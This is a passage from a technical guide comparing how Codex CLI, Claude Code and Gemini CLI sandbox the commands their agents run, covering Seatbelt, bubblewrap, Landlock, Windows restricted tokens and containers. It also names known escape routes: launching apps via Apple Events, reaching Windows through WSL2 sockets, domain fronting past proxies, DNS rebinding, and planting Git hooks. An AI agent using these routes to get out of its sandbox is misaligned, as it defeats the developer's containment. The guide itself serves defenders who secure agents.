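(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow sysctl-read)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write*
  (require-all
    (subpath "/Users/ana/app")
    (require-not (subpath "/Users/ana/app/.git"))))
```

The three rules after `(deny default)` let the command start other programs and read basic facts about the system. The next rule lets it read the whole disk, and the last lets it write anywhere in the project except `.git`. No rule allows network access, so `(deny default)` blocks it. Real build tools need more rules, for example to write to temporary directories.

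The harness applies the profile when it starts the command:

1. The harness runs `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`. It passes the profile as an argument, followed by the original command, as OpenAI describes for Codex.
2. `sandbox-exec` gives the profile to the kernel, which attaches it to the `sandbox-exec` process. The process can't remove the profile afterwards.
3. `sandbox-exec` replaces itself with the command, say `npm test`. This is still the same process, so the profile stays attached.
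4. When `npm` starts another program, the kernel applies the same profile to the new process, and to any process that one starts.
5. Each time one of these processes tries to open a file or make a connection, the kernel checks the profile and returns an error if no rule allows it.

A command can get around the inherited limits by sending a request to a program outside the sandbox. On macOS, `open report.html` starts the browser through a system service, so the browser isn't a child of the command and doesn't inherit its profile. Claude Code therefore blocks Apple Events, the messages that macOS applications use to control each other, which makes `open` fail inside its sandbox. The setting `allowAppleEvents` makes `open` work again, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

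### Generated and ready-made profiles

Codex generates a profile from the current sandbox policy. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen counts this as an advantage of macOS, because changing the limits only means generating different text. OpenAI's *codex-core* README from March 2026 lists optional rules that Codex can add for services such as the user's calendar, contacts or Apple Events. If the user restricts reading, Codex can also allow access to selected system files, so that common tools keep working without access to all of `/System`.

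Claude Code also wraps each shell command separately, using an open-source package that Anthropic publishes. If the user edits the lists of readable and writable paths during a session, the next command runs under the new limits. Some developers make `~/.claude` a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to a folder where they store all their settings. A rule that named only the link would leave the real folder unprotected, so on macOS Claude Code denies access to both.

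Gemini CLI's older sandbox uses ready-made profiles. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an analysis of the source code as of February, found these profiles in files named `sandbox-macos-*.sb`. Gemini CLI selects one and fills in values including the project directory, the home directory and up to five extra workspace directories. Users can also put their own profiles in the project's `.gemini` directory.

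The February code included two "closed" profiles with no network access, which Google's August documentation no longer lists.

Ready-made profiles are easier to inspect because anyone can open the file and read the rules. Generated profiles can fit a project more closely, but the user needs another way to see what they contain. Claude Code lists most of the resolved paths in the Config tab of its `/sandbox` panel. In Codex, a developer can run a command through `codex sandbox macos --log-denials` to see which operations the sandbox refuses.

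### Relying on a deprecated command

Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, as noted in the documentation for ai-jail, an independent sandboxing tool for coding agents. This means Apple advises developers not to use the command and may remove it. Willison (2025) called `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented" when he examined Codex at its launch. According to AI Engineer, the Codex team learned to write profiles largely by studying Chromium's.

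Apple is unlikely to suddenly remove this mechanism, because Chromium depends on the same underlying sandbox. Apple also has no obvious replacement. Its supported App Sandbox requires an application to declare in advance what it needs, which a coding agent that runs arbitrary shell commands can't do.

The more realistic problem is that a macOS update changes what ordinary tools need, and a profile that used to work starts to block them. Because the profile language has no public specification, each company would have to find the cause by experiment. Programs written in Go, including GitHub's `gh` and the infrastructure tool `terraform`, can already fail to verify encrypted connections under Seatbelt. Anthropic usually advises running them outside the sandbox, which gives them the developer's full rights.

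If Apple did remove the command, all three agents would lose their macOS sandbox at once. Codex relies on `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, so the commands it runs would probably fail. Claude Code would probably run commands without a sandbox, as it does by default when a required program is missing. An organisation that requires the sandbox should therefore turn on `failIfUnavailable` for Macs too, even though macOS still includes the command.

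### One command through Codex on Linux

In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Landlock is a kernel feature that restricts file access by path. Seccomp, also a kernel feature, filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Codex has since switched to bubblewrap for files and kept seccomp.

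OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a README last changed in April 2026, describes the current design. Codex's November 2026 release still refers to a bundled copy of bubblewrap, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Suppose the model requests `npm test` in `/home/ana/app`, with the network off:

1. Codex starts a helper program called `codex-linux-sandbox`.
2. The helper looks for `bwrap`, the bubblewrap executable, in the directories on the user's `PATH`. It takes the first one outside the working directory, so a downloaded repository can't supply a fake `bwrap` of its own. If it finds none, it uses the bundled copy.
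3. `bwrap` creates new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system. The process namespace hides other running programs, and the network namespace has no connection to the outside. The user namespace lets an ordinary user create the others without administrator rights.
4. `bwrap` builds the command's view of the disk. It mounts everything as read-only, then mounts the workspace again as writable, then mounts protected paths such as `.git` as read-only on top.
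5. Inside this environment, the helper starts again. It sets a flag that stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining extra rights, and installs a seccomp filter that blocks network calls.
6. The helper runs `npm test`, and every program that the tests start inherits all these limits.

In simplified form, the helper's call to bubblewrap looks like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app \
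      --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git \
      --proc /proc \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      -- codex-linux-sandbox npm test
```

Each mount covers what was there before, so Codex applies broad rules first and narrow ones later. A user can therefore make a project writable, hide its `data` folder and still allow writing to `data/output`.

A Seatbelt rule can protect a path that doesn't exist yet, but bubblewrap protects a path by mounting over it, so something must already be there. If Codex created an empty `.git` as a placeholder, Git could mistake the project folder for a repository. OpenAI therefore decided that Codex on Linux wouldn't protect `.git` or `.agents` in the project root when they are missing, although it still protects a missing `.codex`.

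In a folder without a repository, a sandboxed command on Linux could therefore create `.git` and put a hook in it, which macOS would prevent. The risk is lower by default because Codex recommends `read-only` for folders without version control. A user who has chosen `workspace-write` for such a folder should check for an unexpected `.git` before running Git there.

Rules with wildcards have a similar weakness. If a user sets a rule to hide files matching `**/*.env`, the helper searches for them before the command starts and masks the ones it finds. Users can limit how deep this search goes, which saves time in a large project but leaves any deeper `.env` files readable.

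### What Landlock still does

Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback, which the user has to request by setting `use_legacy_landlock` to `true`. Even then, Codex uses Landlock only if the older policy format can express exactly the same limits. Otherwise it uses bubblewrap, for example when the rules include a custom read-only folder inside a writable one.

Landlock's rules only grant access, so once a process may write to a directory, a further rule can't revoke write access to one of its subdirectories. Bubblewrap can do so with one more mount. Landlock doesn't need a user namespace, however, which makes it appealing on machines where bubblewrap won't start. OpenAI considered switching everyone back to Landlock when older versions of bubblewrap caused failures, but concluded that this would weaken the default sandbox and break the network proxy.

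Codex still accepts the old name, `codex sandbox landlock`, as an alias for `codex sandbox linux`, so a developer who uses it is normally testing bubblewrap.

### One command through Claude Code on Linux

Claude Code also uses bubblewrap for files and a separate network namespace, but it adds a way out through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The proxy runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. Suppose the sandbox is on and the model requests `npm install date-fns`:

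1. Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap and sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell programs where to find the proxy.
2. `npm` reads the variable and asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The network namespace has no route to the proxy, so `socat` relays the request out of it.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with the allowed and denied domains. If the host is on neither list, the permission mode determines what happens.
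5. The proxy looks up the host's address. If the connection passes this check too, the proxy opens it and passes the encrypted data back and forth without reading it.

Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional. It blocks Unix sockets, such as the one Docker uses. A network namespace doesn't block Unix sockets that have a path on disk, so without the filter a sandboxed command may be able to reach services outside the sandbox.

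This gap is serious on WSL2, where Linux programs can start Windows programs because WSL passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket. In May 2026, Anthropic told users that the sandbox blocks this. Its newer documentation adds that the filter has to be installed first. Without it, a command confined to one Linux folder could start PowerShell on the Windows side, where bubblewrap has no effect. WSL2 users can check the `/sandbox` panel to see whether the filter is listed as a missing dependency.

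Claude Code handles missing files differently from Codex. To protect a settings file that doesn't exist yet, it creates an empty read-only placeholder while the command runs, then removes it. If something kills the session before the clean-up, the placeholder stays, and Claude Code may be unable to save the user's choice when they select "Yes, and don't ask again". `claude doctor` lists the leftover files so the user can delete them.

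### Gemini CLI on Linux

Gemini CLI has no documented way to sandbox commands on Linux without a container. The `GEMINI_SANDBOX` variable accepts the names of four container-based methods and `sandbox-exec`, which exists only on macOS. Google's guide doesn't mention bubblewrap or Landlock. Agent Safehouse also found only Seatbelt, Docker and Podman when it read the February code.

Tool sandboxing is harder to judge because Google doesn't say what enforces the limits on Linux. The code may use a mechanism that the guide doesn't mention, especially since the guide has been wrong about this feature before.

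A developer who wants to rely on tool sandboxing on Linux should first test it by turning it on, asking Gemini CLI to create a file in the home directory, and refusing any request for extra permissions. If the file appears, the sandbox isn't limiting writes. In that case, or if the result is unclear, a container is the safer choice.

### Why bubblewrap may not start

Bubblewrap depends on user namespaces, which some Linux distributions restrict as a security measure, and this can disable the coding agent's sandbox. An ordinary program has some administrator powers inside its own user namespace. Those powers apply only within the namespace, but they let the program reach parts of the kernel that are normally closed to it, and attackers have used bugs there to take over machines.

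Ubuntu (24.04 and later) and Debian (13 and later) apply this restriction through AppArmor, a Linux security system that sets permissions for each program, according to ai-jail. The typical error is `bwrap: setting up uid map: Permission denied`.

After Codex began using its bundled copy of bubblewrap by default, commands started to fail on some Ubuntu machines. OpenAI traced the failures to an AppArmor profile that let `/usr/bin/bwrap` create user namespaces but not a copy elsewhere. Codex now prefers the system's version for this reason, and installing the distribution's bubblewrap package is better than relying on the bundled one.

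Installing the package isn't always enough. Anthropic says Ubuntu's default policy blocks bubblewrap even at its normal location, probably because not every Ubuntu machine loads the profile that OpenAI found. A developer can check by running `sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns`, where a result of `1` means the restriction is active.

OpenAI suggests setting this value to `0`, which lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic instead tells users to add an AppArmor profile that gives the permission to `bwrap` alone. This takes a little longer but is better because the rest of the system keeps its protection.

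WSL1 can't create the namespaces that bubblewrap needs, so the Codex and Claude Code sandboxes don't work there. Codex won't run sandboxed commands, and Claude Code shows a message telling the user to upgrade to WSL2 or continue without the sandbox.

Inside a container, bubblewrap may be unable to mount a fresh `/proc`, the directory where Linux provides information about running processes. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting reuses the container's `/proc` instead. This exposes information about other processes in the container, so Anthropic recommends the setting only if the container itself provides enough isolation.

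### Blocking the network or filtering it

Blocking the network entirely, as Codex does by default, is the more reliable method because the kernel only has to refuse every connection. However, it blocks the npm registry along with an attacker's server.

Filtering requires a proxy that checks each host and a barrier that blocks every other route. Environment variables that point to the proxy don't provide that barrier, because a program can ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen's team relied on such variables in an early version of the Windows sandbox and found the protection only "advisory". The network namespace blocks direct connections on Linux, and Seatbelt blocks them on macOS by allowing connections only to the proxy. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* describes the same arrangement for Codex on a Mac when the user turns on its proxy.

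With Gemini CLI, the user supplies the filter. The `proxied` profiles send traffic to the program named in `GEMINI_SANDBOX_PROXY_COMMAND`, so their protection depends on what that program allows.

A proxy can distinguish between hosts and sometimes between ports. In Codex, `*.example.com` matches every subdomain of `example.com` but not `example.com` itself. By default, neither Codex's nor Claude Code's rules distinguish between different uses of the same host, a weakness that let files leak from Claude Cowork.

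Checking the hostname also doesn't guarantee which site a command reaches. Many websites share a large hosting company's servers, so a malicious command can ask the proxy for an allowed site on those servers and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic acknowledges that this technique, called domain fronting, could get past Claude Code's filter. An organisation that needs stronger protection can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. That proxy must do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists and prompts don't apply to traffic sent to it.

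Another trick is to point an allowed hostname to an address on the local machine or network. On a cloud server, any program can often get login credentials from the address `169.254.169.254`. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code has refused hostnames that resolve only to local addresses of this kind, but it still allows approved hostnames on a company's internal network. Codex's proxy blocks internal networks too, unless the user makes an exception.

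Codex's check doesn't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes a hostname's address between the check and the connection. OpenAI advises users who face this threat to add network controls outside Codex.

Filtering also breaks tools that don't use proxies. In Claude Code, most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect even to an allowed host. Git over SSH works on Linux once the host is allowed, but fails on macOS because the connection can't authenticate to the proxy. Local servers also work better on Linux, where each command has a private `localhost`. A test suite can start a web server and connect to it without changing any settings, but it can't directly reach a database already running outside the sandbox.

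The error message often shows which part of Claude Code's sandbox is responsible:

| Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| `Operation not permitted` on macOS or `Network is unreachable` on Linux, when connecting | The tool tried to connect directly instead of through the proxy |
| A 403 response from the proxy | The host isn't allowed, or its name resolves to a local address |
| `Read-only file system` on Linux | The file is in a protected path or outside the writable directories |
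| `setting up uid map: Permission denied` | AppArmor stopped bubblewrap from creating a user namespace |

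## What enforces the limits on Windows?

Windows has no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suits a coding agent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex CLI from user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules. Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox uses integrity levels, a Windows feature that OpenAI considered and rejected. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows.

### The Windows features that OpenAI rejected

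When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users either approved nearly every command, even those that only read files, or gave Codex full access. The team looked at three existing Windows features before designing its own sandbox.

AppContainer is Windows' built-in sandbox for applications. An application declares what it needs, and Windows blocks everything else. The isolation is strong, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model calls, so nobody can write that declaration in advance.

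Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. It runs most software and isolates it well, but Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the tools they have installed, and these are outside the virtual machine. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Mandatory Integrity Control gives processes and files a trust level, such as low, medium or high. A process can't write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the file's permissions would allow it. Codex could have run commands at low integrity and marked the workspace as low, without administrator rights. But then any low-integrity process could write to the workspace, not only Codex's commands. Wiesen considered this much riskier than granting permissions to a single sandbox.

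### How a write-restricted token works

Codex instead uses ordinary file permissions, tied to an identity that only its sandbox has. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier (SID). Each file has an access control list that specifies which SIDs can read, change or run it. A program can create a synthetic SID, which doesn't belong to any real user, and add it to these lists.

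Codex's synthetic SID is `sandbox-write`. During setup, Codex gives it write access to the workspace and any other directories the user has made writable, but denies it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. The Windows version initially left `.agents` unprotected. A developer noticed this while documenting the protection on macOS and Linux, and OpenAI fixed it by late February 2026.

Every Windows process has a token, which records its identity and rights. Codex starts each command with a write-restricted token, which carries an extra list of SIDs. When the command tries to write to a file, Windows makes two checks, and both must pass:

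1. The account running the command must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one SID on the extra list must also have permission.

The extra list contains `sandbox-write`, Everyone (a built-in group that covers all users), and the SID of the current login session. The second check applies only to writing, so a command can read anything its account can read.

Suppose a developer named Ana has a project in `C:\Users\ana\app`, and Codex runs commands under her own account:

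| Where the command tries to write | Ana's account | Extra list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\Users\ana\app\src` | Has permission | `sandbox-write` has permission | Allowed |
| `C:\Users\ana\Documents` | Has permission | No SID has permission | Blocked |
| `C:\Users\ana\app\.git` | Has permission | `sandbox-write` has an explicit denial | Blocked |
| `D:\shared`, which Everyone can change | Has permission | Everyone has permission | Allowed |

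The last row describes a gap in the sandbox. Codex can't protect a folder that the Everyone group can write to, so it warns the user about such folders. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Windows* recommends removing that group's write permission where possible and then restarting Codex.

### The first version and its weak network limits

In the first version, Codex ran commands under the developer's own account with a write-restricted token. This gave Codex precise control over writes and didn't require administrator rights. The main drawback was that Codex had to edit permissions on the developer's real files. These edits can be slow in a large project, and Codex may have to repeat them whenever the boundary changes.

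OpenAI initially treated this version as experimental. OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, an older documentation page, recommended running Codex in a container or in Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). According to the same page, the token came from an AppContainer profile, which conflicts with Wiesen's account. Wiesen is probably right, because *Windows Sandbox*, the code change that introduced the feature, describes a restricted token and access control lists.

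Network access was harder to limit, because adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. Codex tried to make common network tools fail instead:

- It set `HTTPS_PROXY` and similar variables to `127.0.0.1:9`, a dead address on the local machine.
- It set `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` to a command that immediately exits with an error.
- It put a folder of fake `ssh` and `scp` programs ahead of the real ones in the search path.

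These measures stop an ordinary `git push`, and Codex can then ask the user for permission. But malicious code can ignore them and connect directly, as can harmless programs with their own networking code. OpenAI decided that this weakness justified a new design.

### Why Codex creates two Windows accounts

A firewall rule for Codex has to block the sandboxed commands without affecting the developer's other programs, but Windows Firewall can't match a rule to the `sandbox-write` SID in a token. A rule for `python.exe` would block all of the developer's Python programs, and a rule for the developer's account would apply to everything they run.

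The second version solves this by running commands under separate local accounts. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but don't apply to `CodexSandboxOnline`. OpenAI was working on this version by December 2025, and Codex was prompting users to set it up by early January 2026.

OpenAI calls the older version `unelevated` and the new one `elevated`, because setting up the new one requires administrator rights. A separate setup program creates the accounts and firewall rules. It also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where sandboxed commands can't read them. Codex itself still runs without administrator rights.

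After setup, Codex runs a command such as `npm test` as follows:

1. Codex starts a helper, `codex-command-runner.exe`, under the `CodexSandboxOffline` account.
2. The helper creates a write-restricted token from its own token.
3. The helper starts `npm test` with the new token.
4. Any programs that the tests start run under the same restrictions, and the firewall blocks their outbound connections.

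The helper is necessary because Codex runs as the developer, and Windows doesn't reliably let it start a process with another account's restricted token.

By default, both versions also run commands on a private desktop, which separates them from the windows of the developer's other programs.

### The cost of separate accounts

By default, one Windows user can't read another's home directory, so the new accounts couldn't read many of the files that developers' tools need. The setup program gives them read access to the developer's home directory, `C:\Windows`, `C:\Program Files` and a few other places. Granting this access can take a long time, so it runs in the background. If a command still can't read a directory, the user can grant access for the current session by entering `/sandbox-add-read-dir` followed by the directory's full path.

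These permission changes broke other programs. OpenSSH, which many developers use to log in to other machines, rejects a user's private keys if another account can read them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped granting the sandbox accounts access to `~/.ssh` and a few other directories.

One user also traced problems with the Vivaldi browser and the craft program Cricut Design Space to Codex's permission changes, according to Gadget Hacks, a technology news site. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but removing Codex's permission entries did. OpenAI said at the time that users who objected to the broad read access could switch to the unelevated version.

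The SSH fix should also make keys harder to steal, because commands in the elevated sandbox run under an account that no longer gets access to `~/.ssh`. Commands in the unelevated sandbox run as the developer and can read the keys. Switching to the unelevated sandbox to avoid permission problems exposes the keys and also weakens the network limits.

### When Codex falls back to the weaker version

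Setup of the elevated sandbox can fail if the user declines the administrator prompt or if company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall rules. Codex can then switch to the unelevated version, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice. Even after setup succeeds, commands may fail to start. If they fail with error 1385, the cause is usually a company policy that stops the new accounts from logging in the way the sandbox requires.

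Falling back is better than running without a sandbox, because the limits on writing still apply. But a developer who knows only that "the sandbox is on" may assume that it reliably blocks the network. To check, they can ask Codex to run this command and refuse any request for network access:

```
python -c "import socket; socket.create_connection(('example.com', 443), 5)"
```

In the elevated sandbox, the firewall should block the connection and Python should report an error. If the command finishes without an error, the sandbox isn't reliably blocking the network. The test makes a direct connection because `git` or `npm` could fail in the unelevated sandbox too, which would make that sandbox's protection look stronger than it is.

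On a company laptop, the best solution is usually for the IT department to allow the elevated setup. OpenAI also recommends Windows 11. Codex can work on recent versions of Windows 10, but less reliably.

### Microsoft's sandbox for agents

Microsoft is now building the kind of feature that OpenAI found missing. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer specifies which files and network hosts a program can use, and MXC applies those limits through an isolation method that Windows supports. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, already used MXC at the time, and OpenAI was one of Microsoft's partners.

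The MXC preview wasn't ready to replace Codex's sandbox. Microsoft warned in the README that some generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat them as security boundaries yet. On Windows, MXC couldn't yet deny access to particular paths or filter network hosts. Its documentation covered denied paths by October, according to notes by the blogger dsebastien.

MXC offers several isolation methods. Some rely on AppContainer, according to security researchers at Origin. OpenAI had found AppContainer too restrictive for Codex, so MXC's success with coding agents depends partly on whether Microsoft can make ordinary developer tools work within it.

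Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a list of one Codex developer's code changes, shows that Codex added support for MXC in September 2026. Users can select it by setting `windows.sandbox` to `"mxc"`, and Codex then refuses to run a command if MXC isn't available. A separate option, `features.prefer_mxc`, which is off by default, uses MXC where possible and otherwise keeps the existing sandbox.

MXC can't yet do everything that Codex's own sandbox does. When Codex filters network traffic through its proxy, MXC can't stop commands from connecting directly to other servers on the same machine, such as a development database. MXC also doesn't support the private desktop.

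Codex already had an administrator setting, `allowed_sandbox_implementations`, that controls use of the elevated and unelevated versions. It doesn't restrict MXC, so an organisation that wants every developer to use the elevated version can't rely on this setting alone.

### Gemini CLI and low-integrity files

Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox uses the approach that Wiesen rejected. Google says the sandbox runs `icacls`, a Windows command for changing file permissions, to set a "Low Mandatory Level" on the files and directories it needs to write to. It skips system folders such as `C:\Windows`.

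OpenAI's objection applies to this design. Suppose Gemini CLI's sandbox has marked a developer's project directory as low integrity. The developer also has a document viewer that runs at low integrity so that a malicious document can't change their files. If an attacker takes over the viewer, integrity levels no longer stop it from writing to the project. The attacker could change a test script if the file's ordinary permissions allow it, and the script would run with the developer's full rights the next time they ran the tests from their own terminal.

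This attack requires a second vulnerable program, so it is less likely than a mistake by the agent. For many users, the native sandbox is still better than no sandbox. However, it weakens Windows' protection of the project against other programs, and a developer wouldn't expect a security feature to do that.

The labels also remain after the session ends. Files that the sandbox created or changed stay at low integrity until someone resets them. Google gives this command for resetting a file or directory:

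```
icacls "C:\path\to\dir" /setintegritylevel Medium
```

Adding `/T` makes `icacls` include the directory's contents. Codex also leaves permission changes on the disk, but most of them apply only to identities that Codex created, so they don't let unrelated programs write to the project.

Google doesn't explain why it chose integrity levels. A likely reason is that they require no new accounts or administrator rights. Google's engineers also know the feature well from Chromium, whose Windows sandbox combines it with three other mechanisms, including restricted tokens. But Chromium's sandbox encloses parts of a browser, which don't need to edit the user's projects as Gemini CLI does.

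Integrity levels mainly restrict writing. They don't block network connections, so on their own they wouldn't stop a command from sending a readable file to an attacker. The Docker or Podman method is a better choice for developers who need stronger isolation on Windows. It runs the whole program in a container and doesn't change integrity labels on the project.

### Claude Code on Windows

In November 2026, Claude Code's built-in sandbox still didn't support native Windows. Anthropic tells Windows users to run Claude Code in WSL2, a container or a virtual machine. Claude Code's release notes from 30 October to 10 November don't mention a native Windows sandbox.

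Anthropic is working on a Windows sandbox in its separate sandbox runtime. *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a review of version 0.0.65 by the software project Grida, describes an early Windows version that uses a dedicated local account, network filtering, file permissions and a restricted token. This combination is close to Codex's elevated design, and the similarity supports Wiesen's view that no single Windows feature is enough. Grida warns that the Windows version isn't yet a direct substitute for the macOS and Linux ones.

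Anthropic already runs another product, Claude Cowork, in a full virtual machine on Windows (Willison, 2026). A virtual machine suits an agent for office work better than it suits Claude Code, which needs the tools and settings on the developer's own machine.

### Using WSL2 instead

Codex and Claude Code can use their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, where bubblewrap limits file access. OpenAI now recommends Codex's native Windows sandbox by default, and WSL2 for developers who already work in Linux or can't get the native sandbox to work. WSL2 is the simplest way to use Claude Code's built-in sandbox on Windows.

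WSL2 makes the Windows `C:` drive available at `/mnt/c`, so an agent can read the developer's Documents and Downloads folders, as SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) points out. Even with the Linux sandbox on, commands can still read most of the disk by default, including these folders.

SoluTerminal, which makes a terminal for coding agents, suggests turning off access to Windows drives by adding these lines to `/etc/wsl.conf`:

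```ini
[automount]
enabled = false
```

The change takes effect after the developer runs `wsl --shutdown` in Windows. It also stops Windows tools from working inside WSL2, such as `code .`, which opens the current folder in VS Code. A developer who needs those tools can leave the drive available and instead deny the agent access to `/mnt/c`, with a Read permission rule in Claude Code or a permission profile in Codex.

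OpenAI also recommends keeping projects in the Linux home directory, for example `~/code/my-app`, rather than under `/mnt/c`, because file access is faster and permission problems are less common. The agent then doesn't need write access to any part of the Windows drive.

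## Which containers and standalone runtimes can replace the built-in sandbox?

All three agents can run entirely inside a container or virtual machine, which replaces the built-in sandbox. Gemini CLI can start a container itself. For Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic and OpenAI publish example containers that developers copy into their projects. Both companies have also released commands that sandbox any program, `srt` from Anthropic and `codex sandbox` from OpenAI. Google documents no equivalent.

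### What changes when the whole agent is inside

Suppose a developer, Ana, runs Claude Code in a container and mounts her project folder, `/home/ana/app`, so that it's available inside. The agent's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers also run in the container, so they can't open `/home/ana/.ssh`. Remote MCP servers run outside the container, on someone else's computer.

The mounted project is still exposed, so if the agent deletes `src`, Ana loses her real files. A plain container also lacks the protected paths of the built-in sandboxes, so a command can plant a Git hook that later runs outside the container. She can prevent this by mounting `.git` read-only, but then the agent can't commit.

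Credentials are the other weak point, because any program in the container may be able to read them. The container usually holds at least one API key or login token, since the agent has to sign in to its model provider. Ana should supply only the credentials the task needs, such as a GitHub token that works for a single repository.

Containers on Linux share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic recommends one when a security policy requires that separation. The distinction matters less on a Mac, where Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. But a Linux container can't run Apple's development tools, so you can't use one to build an iPhone app.

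### Gemini CLI's container methods

To run Gemini CLI in a Docker container, a developer sets one environment variable:

```bash
export GEMINI_SANDBOX=docker
gemini -p "build the project"
```

By default, the container uses Google's image `ghcr.io/google/gemini-cli:latest`. Gemini CLI mounts the current directory at the same absolute path as on the host, so `/home/ana/app` is also `/home/ana/app` inside the container. File paths in error messages and project settings therefore work in both places. Podman works the same way.

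If the default image lacks a compiler or library that the project needs, the developer can name another image in `GEMINI_SANDBOX_IMAGE`. This also avoids the `latest` tag, whose contents can change between sessions. Google also describes an automatic build from `.gemini/sandbox.Dockerfile`, but according to its troubleshooting notes, this works only for people who run Gemini CLI from source. Anyone who installed it through npm has to build the image separately.

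The `SANDBOX_MOUNTS` variable adds folders from outside the project. They are read-only unless the developer adds `:rw`, so the agent can read a shared library but not change it. Mounting the whole home directory would bring back most of the risk that the container removes.

Google's guide doesn't describe any network limits for these containers, and Docker allows outgoing connections by default. A container protects files that the developer hasn't mounted, but a malicious install script could still upload the project's source code.

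gVisor gives a container stronger isolation from the host. In an ordinary container, when `npm test` opens a file, its system call goes directly to the host's kernel. With gVisor, a separate kernel written in Go intercepts the call and handles it in user space, where ordinary programs run. An attacker then has far less direct access to bugs in the real kernel.

Google calls gVisor the strongest isolation available in Gemini CLI. It runs only on Linux and requires Docker and gVisor's own runtime, `runsc`. gVisor can slow down tasks that make many system calls, such as installing packages with thousands of small files. It also doesn't protect a key that is already inside the container, so it is worth using mainly for code that might try to attack the kernel.

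LXC, which Google labels experimental, runs a complete Linux system with its own background services. It suits tools such as Snapcraft that don't work in an ordinary Docker container. Gemini CLI doesn't create the LXC container, so the developer has to do it first:

```bash
lxc launch ubuntu:24.04 gemini-sandbox
export GEMINI_SANDBOX=lxc
gemini -p "build the project"
```

Because the container persists between sessions, anything malicious that one session installs could still be there for the next. A developer who works on untrusted code should delete the container and create a new one for each session.

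The setting `GEMINI_SANDBOX=true` doesn't name a sandboxing method, so Gemini CLI selects one. Google says the CLI never detects `runsc` automatically, but doesn't give a rule for selecting among the other methods.

| Method | What the developer has to set up | Does `true` select it? |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Docker, running | Probably, if it is available |
| Podman | Podman, running | Probably, if it is available |
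| gVisor | Linux, Docker and `runsc` | No, the developer has to name it |
| LXC | Linux and a running LXC container | Probably not |

On a Mac, `true` may well select Seatbelt, even if Docker is running. Naming the method is safer, because the developer then knows which limits to expect.

Some developers run Gemini CLI inside a Docker container. To turn on Gemini CLI's sandbox there, they have to share the host's Docker socket with that container. Gemini CLI uses the socket to start a second container alongside the first. Any program in the first container can then control Docker on the host, so only the second container provides protection.

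### Dev containers for Claude Code and Codex

A dev container is a Docker container that VS Code or a compatible editor manages, using files in the project's `.devcontainer` directory. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish an example with a firewall that allows outgoing connections only to listed destinations.

Anthropic's example is in the `claude-code` repository and uses `iptables`, a standard Linux firewall tool. Developers copy it into their project, then adjust the allowed destinations, the base image and the version of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the firewall makes this kind of setup suitable for unattended work with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

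The firewall covers every program in the container, including MCP servers and tools that ignore proxy settings. However, `iptables` matches network addresses, not hostnames, and a website's address can change. An address list that was correct when the container started may later block the right server or allow a different one. OpenAI warns about this in its example and tells developers who depend on the list to refresh the addresses or use a firewall that filters by hostname.

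OpenAI's example uses Ubuntu 24.04 and keeps Codex's configuration and the user's command history between sessions. After copying it into a project, a developer can start it without VS Code:

```bash
devcontainer up --workspace-folder . \
  --config .devcontainer/devcontainer.secure.json
```

If the container allows bubblewrap, Codex can run inside it with the normal sandbox on. Otherwise, the developer starts Codex with `danger-full-access` and relies on the container alone.

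Keeping Codex's normal sandbox on inside the container is better than turning it off with `danger-full-access`. The container has to let Codex contact OpenAI, but the inner sandbox can still block network access for the commands Codex runs, and it keeps `.git` read-only. With `danger-full-access`, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, so OpenAI advises using this setup only with trusted repositories.

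Claude Code has the same problem because its login is also inside the container. Anthropic's suggestion to let it work unattended is reasonable when the developer trusts the project, but the firewall isn't enough for code from a stranger, which could still send stolen data to an allowed site that accepts uploads.

Committing a dev container to a repository gives everyone on a team the same setup, but a developer can still start Claude Code directly on their laptop. Anthropic tells organisations that want to prevent this to use device management or software allowlisting tools.

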